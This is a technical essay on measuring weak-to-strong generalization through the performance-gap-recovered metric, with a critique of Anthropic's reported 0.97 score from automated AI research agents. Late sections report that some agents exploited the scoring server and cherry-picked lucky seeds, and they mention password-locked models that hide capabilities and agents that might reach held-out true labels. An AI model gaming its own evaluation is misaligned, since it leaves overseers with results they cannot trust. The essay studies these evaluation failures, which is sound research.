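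Some of the knowledge that a supervisor adds may come from true labels it was trained on, for examples that the ceiling model never saw. In the chess experiments, the network that selected reliable labels had also learned from true labels on separate puzzles. Training the ceiling model on these examples as well tests this explanation. The resulting score is a diagnostic and should not replace the usual ceiling in the reported PGR. If the student still outperforms the ceiling model, it should do so mainly on examples that the supervisor got right.

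### Labels that train better than the truth

Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) proved in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* that a student can do better when trained on a supervisor's labels than on correct ones, even if the supervisor has less information about each example. They studied linear regression with more features than training examples, where many models fit the training labels perfectly, and analyzed the one with the smallest weights.

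Such a model recovers only a fraction of each feature's true weight. For a feature with variance λ_i, the fraction is

r_i = λ_i / (λ_i + τ)

where τ takes the value that makes all the fractions add up to the number of examples, n. The fit recovers most of the weight of high-variance features and little of the weight of low-variance ones. The low-variance features still affect the true labels, but the model has too few examples to learn their effect and partly attributes it to other features. A supervisor that ignores them produces labels that are less accurate but easier to learn from. Ildiz and colleagues showed that the best choice is to keep the features for which

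1 − (1 − r_i)² > Ω, where Ω = (1/n) Σ r_i²

If the variances fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, Ω is close to 0.5 for large n, and the supervisor should drop every feature with r_i below about 0.29. That leaves roughly the n strongest features.

This supervisor has the exact weights of the features it keeps, as if it had been trained on unlimited data, while the ceiling model is trained on only n true labels. However, Ildiz and colleagues proved that when feature variances and their contributions to the labels follow power laws, even the best possible supervisor cannot make the student's error fall faster as n grows than true labels do. In their setting, no supervisor's labels can outperform the true ones when there are more examples than features.

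In an experiment with real images, Ildiz and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on labels from three small image classifiers. Each student beat its supervisor but fell short of its ceiling, the same model trained on true labels. They attribute the shortfall to the supervisors not selecting features in the way the theory requires.

With Llama 3 8B's 4,096 activations as features, an unpenalised probe ceiling fitted on 2,000 examples is in the range where this effect could occur. The theory covers squared error, while most probes use logistic loss, so 4,096 is only a rough guide. If the student's lead disappears as the ceiling's training set grows well beyond 4,096 examples, either this effect or random label noise could explain it. Refitting the smaller ceiling with cleaned labels would separate the two, because cleaning removes the noise but leaves the low-variance features in place.

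## How to test whether the ceiling measures what the model already knew

Reading PGR as the share of a model's latent knowledge that weak labels elicited requires three premises:

- Training on true labels adds no relevant knowledge.
- It draws out all the relevant knowledge that the model already had.
- The student's gain over its supervisor comes from that same knowledge.

Errors in the ceiling can cancel out. If training taught the model to answer an extra 4% of the questions but failed to bring out existing knowledge that would have answered a different 4%, C would match the model's latent knowledge by chance.

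No experiment can list everything a model learned in pretraining. An experimenter can, however, limit how much the model could learn during the experiment and see how much of the ceiling score survives. If the model scores P under such a limit, then

share of the gap that required no teaching ≥ (P − W) / (C − W)

With W at 65%, C at 82% and P at 78%, at least 13 of the 17 points between W and C, or 76%, reflect what the model already knew. The other 4 points could be new knowledge, or existing knowledge that the limited method failed to bring out. A high P is therefore good evidence that the model learned little from the true labels, but a low P is inconclusive.

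### Prompting the model without training it

A prompt can describe a task and include a few solved examples without changing the model's weights. Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their language tasks, which covered reading comprehension, science, social situations and ethics. The zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction and the question, and the 5-shot prompts added five examples with true labels.

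Both kinds of prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest models, where 5-shot prompting became competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits of information, which is enough to pick out one of 32 possible tasks but not to teach a model science. When 5-shot prompting matches the fine-tuned ceiling, the model probably learned most of what the ceiling measures during pretraining.

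For the smaller models, the comparison doesn't settle whether the ceiling measures what the model already knew. A pretrained model can have the knowledge a task needs and still score no better than chance, even with a carefully optimised prompt. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained models' zero-shot scores were often no better than chance on tasks where the same models did well after training without any true labels.

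The chess results show why the model's zero-shot accuracy should be reported alongside W, S and C. The GPT-4 family's pretraining data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher, and Burns and colleagues wrote each puzzle in the same notation as those games. Zero-shot accuracy was therefore a strong baseline, and some students with much weaker supervisors scored below it.

PGR does not account for the strong model's accuracy before training. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the strong model solves 40% before training, the student solves 35%, and the ceiling model solves 60%. PGR is 15/40, or 38%, although training on the weak labels made the strong model worse. It would therefore be wrong to say that the weak labels elicited 38% of the model's extra knowledge.

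### Training on few labels

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning to the level of OpenAI's o1-preview. It interprets this as elicitation, arguing that the model could already reason and only learned to write its reasoning out. That is plausible, but an example with written-out reasoning contains far more information than a yes-or-no label, so the number of examples is a poor measure of how much they could teach the model.

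Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure it in bits instead. During the first pass through the data, the model predicts each label before training on it. If it gives the correct label a probability of p, its loss is −log₂ p bits. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), adds up these losses over n labels and subtracts what the finished model would lose on n new examples:

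EDL = Σ (loss on each label before training on it) − n × (final test loss)

The EDL estimates how much generalizable information the model absorbed from the labels. Random labels give an EDL close to zero because nothing the model learns from them helps with new examples.

Suppose a ceiling model trains on 5,000 yes-or-no labels and finishes with a test loss of 0.55 bits. If its loss on each label, measured just before training on that label, averaged 0.60 bits, EDL is 5,000 × (0.60 − 0.55), or 250 bits. If the average was 0.85 bits, EDL is 1,500 bits, and the model could have learned much more from the labels.

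Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows if training elicits an existing ability, because the first few labels show the model which of its abilities to use. If training teaches a new skill, they expect that EDL per example may rise for a while, because the model has to see several parts of the skill before it can generalise. An experimenter who already trains the ceiling on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 labels can check for these patterns in the training logs. The loss should cover only the answer, since learning an answer format produces an early drop unrelated to the skill.

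They also preview a causal test in which teaching models a skill in advance, such as multiplication, changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure responds to prior knowledge. It also casts doubt on the claim in *Continually self-improving AI* that pretraining sets the true ceiling on performance, since the models in this test acquired the skill after pretraining. *Bits That Count*, which tests the same measure on several model families, reports that a few bits from a single example are often enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum performance.

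On average, a yes-or-no label cannot supply more than one bit about anything, so the limit of five bits for a 5-shot prompt's labels still holds. Donoway and colleagues' argument that a single such label can supply many bits about which rule governs a task needs correcting. Their formal statement assumes that exactly one of m possible rules fits the label and that the rules divide evenly between the possible labels. With two labels, both conditions hold only if m is 2, and the label then supplies one bit. A surprising label can occasionally rule out many candidates, but this does not raise the average above one bit.

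A low EDL does not prove that the model already had the knowledge, because a new rule can be short. For example, a few bits could be enough to teach a model to prefer the shorter reply in RAIL. Donoway and colleagues caution that EDL depends on the training algorithm and does not measure knowledge.

### Training few parameters

The experimenter can also restrict how much the model can store. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained small, randomly chosen sets of a model's parameters and left the rest fixed. Training between 10 and 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

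These percentages are not PGRs, because their floor is the untrained strong model. Some of the first 50% may come from learning the answer format. Even so, 100 parameters of 32 bits each can hold at most 400 bytes, which leaves little room for new knowledge. The 95% result is weaker evidence, since 10,000 such parameters could hold 40,000 bytes.

However, a small parameter count is not enough on its own, because an easy task may need few parameters even if the model knows nothing about it. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks through a small number of random directions in weight space. An image dataset with 100 classes needed more directions than one with 10, although the two networks were almost the same size. Repeating the run with the same architecture and random weights would show how much pretraining contributes.

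Donoway and colleagues combine the two kinds of limit by dividing EDL by the number of trainable parameters. They report that a shrinking LoRA adapter starts to score below full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when training elicits a capability, and above 1 bit per parameter when it teaches one. A rank-1 adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters. If a ceiling with an EDL of 250 bits first fell behind full fine-tuning at that size, the ratio would be about 0.03 bits per parameter, which suggests elicitation. Nobody has yet explained why the thresholds fall at these values, so they are better used as a rough guide.

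### Training without labels

Label-free training removes true labels altogether. Wen and colleagues introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels the training examples itself. The method searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

U = α × Σ log P(label i | example i and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

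The sum is large when the model can predict each label from the others, which should happen when the labels all follow one concept the model has already learned. The second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same question as correct. Without this term, the search can end up giving every example the same label.

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. It also occasionally accepts changes that lower U, but less often as the search goes on. The experimenter can then fine-tune the model on the finished labels as if they were true.

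| Task | Labels from ICM | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

In each case, training with true labels added about one point. These ceilings therefore come close to measuring what the models could already do. Human annotators scored only 60% on the blog posts, so the result isn't limited to tasks that people do well.

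It also matters which labels are wrong. ICM's labels contained some errors, so the models might simply have been good at ignoring mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping true labels until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. The models did substantially worse with these labels in the prompt than with ICM's. ICM's mistakes probably fit the model's own understanding of the task, which makes them less disruptive than random ones.

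"Label-free" describes only this stage of training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) points out that the whole pipeline, including pretraining, is semi-supervised. That doesn't undermine the test, which is meant to measure what the model knew before the experiment, regardless of where the model learned it.

### Where label-free methods fail

Wen and colleagues built one task on which ICM was bound to fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but told the model only to choose the better poem. Llama 70B did no better than chance with ICM's labels. The model can surely recognise the word "sun", but had no way of knowing that this was the criterion. True labels would have taught it the criterion, and C would have risen because the model had learned what the experimenter wanted, not because it had become better at reading poems.

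A gap between true-label and label-free training can therefore arise because the true labels specify the task or because the label-free method has a weakness. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of true labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one. Either the smaller model learned more from the true labels, or ICM was worse at drawing out what that model knew.

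The close match may not extend to larger training sets. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for their main benchmarks. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested simpler label-free methods on the same datasets and found that some gained nothing from more data. They suggest, but did not test, that ICM might also fall behind true labels on large training sets. A ceiling model trained on 50,000 labels could therefore have learned more from them than the table suggests.

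Their experiments also had favourable conditions: balanced classes, an objective answer to every question, and no common feature more prominent than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues removed these conditions one at a time in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They tested datasets in which political leaning or sentiment might be more prominent than truth, training sets dominated by one class, and tasks the model could not solve. They also tried combining several label-free predictors, and mixing label-free training with true labels on easy examples, but found no technique that performed reliably on all three challenges.

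Label-free probes have a similar weakness. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits a linear probe by requiring consistent answers to a statement and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy this requirement, so the probe may find whatever is most prominent in the activations. In a talk on the paper, the speaker described a dataset that includes the opinions of an anti-capitalist character called Alice, and said that about half of the CCS probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

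Wen and colleagues measured CCS accuracies of 67% on GSM8K and 63% on TruthfulQA. Even these figures overstate how well CCS works without labels, because the researchers used true labels to choose the best layer and to decide which side of the probe's boundary meant "true". A low CCS score is therefore weak evidence that a probe ceiling learned its task from the labels.

### Whether training draws out everything

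If another method scores above C without teaching the model anything new, then true-label training did not draw out all the relevant knowledge. In one possible example, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct moves for easy chess puzzles and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. The models did about as well as they had zero-shot, or slightly worse, even though their average over all puzzles improved. A ceiling model trained on easy examples can therefore miss knowledge needed for hard ones. This matters in practice because true labels are usually easier to get for easy examples.

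An experimenter cannot tell from a score below C what knowledge remains hidden. Testing for that requires a model whose knowledge is known in advance. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out those capabilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best, and few-shot prompting worked reasonably well. Activation steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs, was not effective.

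The same design could test a recipe for building ceilings. If the locked model scores 80% with the password and the recipe reaches only 74% without it, the recipe misses at least 6 points of ability the model is known to have. A score of 80% without the password would be encouraging, but the model might have relearned part of the task from the true labels. The test should therefore use few labels or be repeated with a model that never had the capability.

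Passing this test would still be weak evidence about ordinary models. Hofstätter and colleagues hid the capabilities by training the models, and further training may easily undo that. Knowledge that pretraining never connected to the model's answers could be harder to reach. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, so their results in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* have the same limitation. Methods that used only the model's outputs and methods that examined its activations both revealed the word, but a single word is a small piece of knowledge.

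The "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) had learned to answer correctly in some contexts and wrongly in others. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover correct answers from the activations even when the model's output was wrong. So we can't conclude from a wrong answer alone that a model lacks the information.

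*Inside-Out* (2025) found that language models consistently held more factual knowledge internally than they expressed, even though nobody had trained them to hide it. The size of the gap varied, and in the most extreme case a model knew an answer perfectly, by the paper's definition, but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts. This matters most for ceilings on tasks where the model has to write an answer, such as finding a chess move, because on a yes-or-no task it only has to recognise the answer.

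### Information that the model may not use or believe

High probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the information or believes it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) sorts user requests along three axes: the source of the information they need, how the model has to transform it, and whether the task affects the outside world. With one linear probe per axis on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it predicted all three labels correctly for 94% of 920 test requests, before the model began its response. The activations distinguish these kinds of request, but the probes learned the categories from labels, so their accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the same categories when it answers.

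One way to test whether the model uses the information a probe found is to change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers change accordingly. If they do, the later layers respond to that direction. If they don't, the result is hard to interpret, because activation steering also failed in *The Elicitation Game*, where the models certainly had the capabilities.

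Establishing what a model believes is even harder. A direction that separates true statements from false ones may track what most people think, or what the author of a text would say. Both agree with the truth on most datasets, so a probe can score well without finding the model's beliefs. Fine-tuned ceilings have the same problem, for example when the training labels are the GPT-4 preferences in UltraFeedback. Reporting C separately for questions on which common opinion is wrong would show whether the probe or fine-tuned model tracks common opinion or the truth.

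### Where the student's gain comes from

Even if C measured latent knowledge perfectly, the student might have improved for another reason, such as early stopping or knowledge that the supervisor adds. Medvedev and colleagues analysed students that had no pretraining and could still beat their supervisors, so a gain doesn't prove that training elicited latent knowledge.

Burns and colleagues provide some evidence that the students drew on latent knowledge. They put the weak supervisor's labels into a 5-shot prompt, which gives the model very little opportunity to learn from the supervisor. With the largest students, this matched or beat naive fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better still. They also found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to copy them.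 This is consistent with larger models relying more on their own knowledge, but another model's mistakes may also just be harder for larger models to fit.

A more direct check compares individual answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 350 of 1,000 test questions wrong, and the student corrects 150 of them. With a good prompt and no training, the strong model answers 210 of the 350 correctly, or 60%. If the student's corrections were unrelated to what the prompted model knows, the prompted model would also be right on about 60% of the 150, or 90 questions. If the corrections came entirely from knowledge that the prompt also brings out, it would be right on nearly all 150. Some extra overlap is likely even without shared knowledge of this kind, because easy questions are easy for most models. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated model that has the same accuracy as the prompted one gives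 an estimate of that overlap.

The experimenter can also train students from different pretraining checkpoints on the same weak labels, as Yao and colleagues did, and include one student with random weights. If that student gains nearly as much as the pretrained ones, latent knowledge explains little of the result.

### Pretraining on human text

Even if all three premises hold for today's models, the results could be too optimistic about future ones because of what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Language models learn from text in which people have already answered many of the questions that researchers later use for testing. Simple science questions like those in SciQ, for example, very probably appeared in some form in the pretraining data of the GPT-4 family. But nobody has written down answers to questions that only a superhuman model can solve. A future model might learn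 those answers through reinforcement learning or by predicting other kinds of data, and Burns and colleagues expect that knowledge to be harder to elicit.

They suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting should work best on text that resembles the pretraining data. If so, the close match between 5-shot prompting and the fine-tuned ceiling shows only that the largest models already knew how to do those seven tasks, not that a prompt would bring out knowledge they had never seen in written form. Label-free methods face a similar problem, since Wen and colleagues could not check whether Llama's pretraining data contained their benchmarks. As partial reassurance, they point to an experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet on production data that was certainly not in its pretraining set. The label-free reward model in that experiment produced an assistant that on average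 matched one trained with human labels, but did worse on maths and code.

Burns and colleagues answer the leakage objection with their AlexNet experiment. The DINO image models were pretrained without classification labels and can't be prompted for an answer, yet students built on them clearly outperformed AlexNet. So weak-to-strong generalization does not require a model whose pretraining included the answers.

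The experiment covers only part of the problem. People can recognise the objects in the photographs and see the differences between classes. Pretraining also cannot have taught DINO which names people use for the classes, so the ceiling probes had to learn them from the true labels. A closer test would use a skill that does not appear in a model's pretraining text, that the model learned through reinforcement learning, and that has answers a computer can check.

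## Checking a reported figure: the 0.97 of Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that nine AI agents running its Claude Opus 4.6 model had almost closed the gap between a weakly supervised student and its ceiling. The student's task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is Anthropic's shorter announcement.

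Each agent proposed methods, wrote code and trained models with no human direction beyond a vague starting point. It sent its predictions to a server that held the true labels and returned a PGR. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open models with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. They trained on separate parts of two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test examples came from those datasets and two others, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

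### The raw scores

Wen, Qiu and colleagues give results as PGR and do not state W, S or C, saying only that the gap between the two models was substantial. The project calculates PGR from accuracies, according to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a description of the released code.

The two students' gains can be compared without the raw scores. If both PGRs use the same floor and ceiling, the agents' best student gained about 4.2 times (0.97/0.23) as much accuracy over the supervisor as the best human-tuned student. This ratio does not depend on C, so a badly trained ceiling could explain why the agents' PGR is so close to 1, but not why they did better than the human-tuned method.

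The size of the improvement is unknown, since a PGR of 0.97 means a gain of 4.85 points if the gap is 5 points and 19.4 points if it is 20. Wen and colleagues give no standard error for the 0.97, and without the three scores and the number of test examples a reader can't calculate one with the error formula.

They also don't explain how they combined the familiar and unfamiliar test data into one PGR. Here is an invented example with the same number of examples in each half:

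| Test data | W | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as training | 65% | 72% | 75% | 0.70 |
| New datasets | 60% | 66% | 64% | 1.50 |
| Both, pooled | 62.5% | 69% | 69.5% | 0.93 |

Averaging the two PGRs gives 1.10, while pooling the examples before computing PGR gives 0.93. The student fell well short of its ceiling on one half and passed it on the other, which neither figure shows. A reviewer should therefore ask for W, S and C on each test dataset.

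### The ceiling's training recipe

Anthropic describes a PGR of 1 in two ways. In the main text of the announcement, it is "the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver". In a graph caption, it means that the method matches a model trained on ground-truth labels. Only the caption's weaker claim follows from how the experiment works. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also makes the stronger claim, explaining a score of 1 as the student reaching its full capability.

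Wen and colleagues don't report how many true labels the ceiling model used, how long it trained, how they chose its settings or how many seeds they ran, so a reader can't tell whether its training steps matched the student's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization and PGR Metric*, a short online summary of the project's instructions, mentions that training uses LoRA but gives no rank and no details of the ceiling.

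The missing information matters more than usual because the agents spent 800 hours improving the student. If the researchers trained the ceiling once with standard settings, C could easily be a point or two below what the same model can reach with true labels. If the gap between the weak teacher's score and C were 10 points, raising C by one point would lower the PGR from 0.97 to 0.88.

Other researchers could check this fairly easily by training their own ceiling models, since the released package includes labelled data and Wen and colleagues say that each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours. Anyone who also reruns the agents should avoid the option that runs them directly on the local machine, because SourcePulse warns that this mode may not isolate them well enough to keep them from the true labels.

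If the ceiling model was trained only on HelpSteer data, it is a source-domain ceiling for RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. A PGR near 1 on those datasets would then not rule out a large loss from the change of domain.

### Aids that the ceiling may not have had

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. None of the five has the reported 0.97, so it isn't possible to list the aids that the winning student received. The method that scored 0.93 shows what to look for. It has these steps:

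1. Fit label-free CCS probes to the strong model's activations and keep the layer whose probe has the lowest loss. Of the probe's two possible directions, pick the one that agrees with most of the weak labels.
2. Resample the training set so that examples on which the probe and the weak label agree appear more often.
3. Fine-tune the student on these examples with the weak labels, showing each pair of replies in both orders.
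4. Make small random changes to the student's LoRA weights and move towards the ones that make its predictions more confident and more consistent between the two orders. This step uses no labels.
5. Repeat all of this with 16 seeds. For each test pair, average the student's predictions over both orders, then combine the 16 results after dropping the most extreme 15% at each end.

Averaging over both orders removes some of a model's bias towards the first or second reply. Suppose a student gives reply A a 60% chance of being better when A comes first, but a 30% chance when A comes second. The average is 45%, so the method chooses B.

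A model trained on true labels can have the same bias, and combining 16 models usually helps whatever labels they learned from. Wen and colleagues do not say whether the ceiling model received either aid. If it did not, part of the 0.93 comes from using 16 models instead of one. With W at 60%, S at 69.3% and C at 70%, PGR is 0.93. If the two aids raised C to 72%, PGR would fall to 0.78.

The best comparison would rerun the whole method with true labels in place of the weak ones. A version needing less compute would train 16 ordinary ceiling models and combine their predictions in the same way, which would take less than 32 hours of fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues also do not say whether the students behind the human-tuned 0.23 used several seeds or both orders. Part of the difference between 0.23 and 0.93 could come from such aids, which have little to do with weak supervision.

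### Choosing a method by its test score

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the resulting PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test set "essentially" a validation set. The new datasets don't solve this problem, because their examples also counted towards the score the agents were trying to raise.

The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 100 methods are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 4 points in PGR, the best method would look about 10 points better than it is. All the methods share the same test examples, however, so they share some of their error, and that part cannot favour any one method. But the agents built new methods on earlier winners, so later methods could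 gradually overfit to the test set.

Chance selection of this kind is very unlikely to account for the whole rise from 0.23 to 0.97. With 100 independent tries, the standard error would have to be about 0.30. Selection could easily produce a smaller difference, such as the one between 0.90 and 0.97. Wen and colleagues don't report how many submissions the agents made, so we can't estimate how much selection raised the score.

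The outcome also depended on the search. A second group of nine agents, which started without separate research directions, reached almost three times the human PGR, or a little under 0.69. Wen and colleagues ran one group of each kind in this comparison, so it is hard to say how much a repeated search would change the result.

Some agents also manipulated the score, for example by exploiting the scoring server or repeatedly picking lucky seeds. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

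A follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, more carefully separates choosing a method from testing it. The researchers had agents improve models on ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. For each problem, the agents optimised scores on three to five benchmarks, while a further benchmark stayed hidden from them. When the researchers used that hidden benchmark to pick a method for additional tests, they called it a validation set. The final test was a simulated audit that had played no part in choosing the method. The researchers also warn that their agents' best score on the optimised benchmarks is "biased upwards", because it is the highest of roughly 150 scores.

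Their measure resembles PGR but has a different floor and ceiling:

fraction closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The ceiling is a perfect score of 1, so a badly trained ceiling model can't inflate the result. But a low recovered fraction may only mean that no training could bring the strong model near a perfect score.

### High scores without the weak labels or the student's knowledge

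Wen and colleagues also built a mathematics task and a coding task, in which the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They tried to prevent shortcuts, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect coding solutions at every level of difficulty, so that the student could not infer correctness from difficulty alone. The agents still found ways to score well that, according to the researchers, used neither the weak supervision nor the strong model's latent abilities.

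On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could judge a solution by comparing its answer with the others. On coding, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to check directly whether they worked. They also grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.

This is the study's most important finding for anyone who reads PGR as a measure of latent knowledge. Suppose that checking for the most common answer classifies 88% of solutions correctly, while the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling model 85%. PGR is then 28/25, or 1.12, even though no model has had to judge any mathematics. PGR depends only on accuracies, so its value is the same whether those accuracies come from the student's pretraining, the weak labels or a count of repeated answers.

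The ceiling can include some of these shortcuts but not others. A model trained on true labels could learn to recognise the style of an AI model that often writes faulty code, which would raise C even though the model understood programming no better. But if the model judges one solution at a time, it can't see which answer is most common among the other solutions. A student trained with that information could score above the ceiling without knowing more.

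Testing on harder problems did not expose the shortcuts. The second mathematics test set came from AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, and the second coding test set contained harder problems than the training set. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on patterns in the data also worked on these test sets, which still contained the useful patterns.

They used the chat task for the main search because such tricks worked less well on it. That makes the 0.97 more credible, but it doesn't show where the student's gain came from. A useful control would be to run the winning method with the weak labels shuffled. If PGR stayed high, the weak supervisor would have contributed little. A low PGR would show that the labels mattered, but not how much information the method took from them. In the 0.93 method, for example, the probe needs the weak labels only to decide which of its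 two directions means "better", although later steps also train on them.

If most of the gain came from the probe, that would be fairly good evidence that the strong model already encoded something about people's preferences, and weak evidence about learning from a flawed supervisor. Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed methods that do not rely on weak-to-strong generalization, so a high PGR in their study doesn't by itself demonstrate such generalization. The elicitation checks, such as prompting the student without training it, would help distinguish the two explanations.

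### Mathematics, coding and a production model

To see whether the methods worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues took two that the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to the mathematics and coding tasks. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human baseline was about half that. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

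These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the two methods on these tasks. But the tests are not completely independent, because the researchers allowed themselves to tune the methods' settings for each new task, although they kept the components fixed. They don't say which labels they used for tuning. If they chose the settings by test score, 0.94 and 0.47 are also somewhat too high. The same questions about the ceilings remain, since W, S and C are missing here too.

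The trial on a production model went less well. Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best version improved accuracy on the held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They report no PGR for the trial.

Wen and colleagues report that the method used in this trial scored 0.78 on the original chat task, although Anthropic and The Decoder both describe it as the agents' best method. The failed trial is therefore not direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

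The method corrects weak labels by combining them with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose a supervisor that is right 80% of the time prefers reply A, while the strong model gives A only a 10% chance of being better. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

odds for A = (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 0.44

The probability for A is then about 31%, so the corrected label favours B. If the strong model gives A a 50% chance, the result is 80%, the same as relying on the supervisor alone. Wen and colleagues report that the probabilities from Sonnet's base model were too close to 50% to correct many labels. They had asked it to choose between A and B with a single token. They suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out more of its knowledge, but they have not tested this.

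To address both the shortcuts and the uneven transfer, they recommend that agents work on several datasets during the search and that researchers then test the resulting ideas on entirely new ones. Chen and colleagues provide some support for using several datasets. When their agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, but when they optimised several, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. Beating an untrained model is much easier than matching a ceiling, so this does not confirm that a PGR near 1 would hold on new data.

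### What to state when reporting PGR

- W, S and C for each test dataset, with the metric, the number of test examples and the rule for combining several datasets.
- How the ceiling model learned: fine-tuning or a probe, the number and source of its true labels, its training steps and how much tuning it received.
- Every aid the student had, such as several seeds or averaging over answer order, and whether the ceiling model had it too.
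- The number of seeds for each score and a standard error for PGR.
- Any use of true labels in training or choosing the student.
- How many methods and settings the experimenters scored on the test set, and the chosen method's PGR on data that played no part in the choice.
- The strong model's accuracy before training, and the student's accuracy when the weak labels are shuffled.
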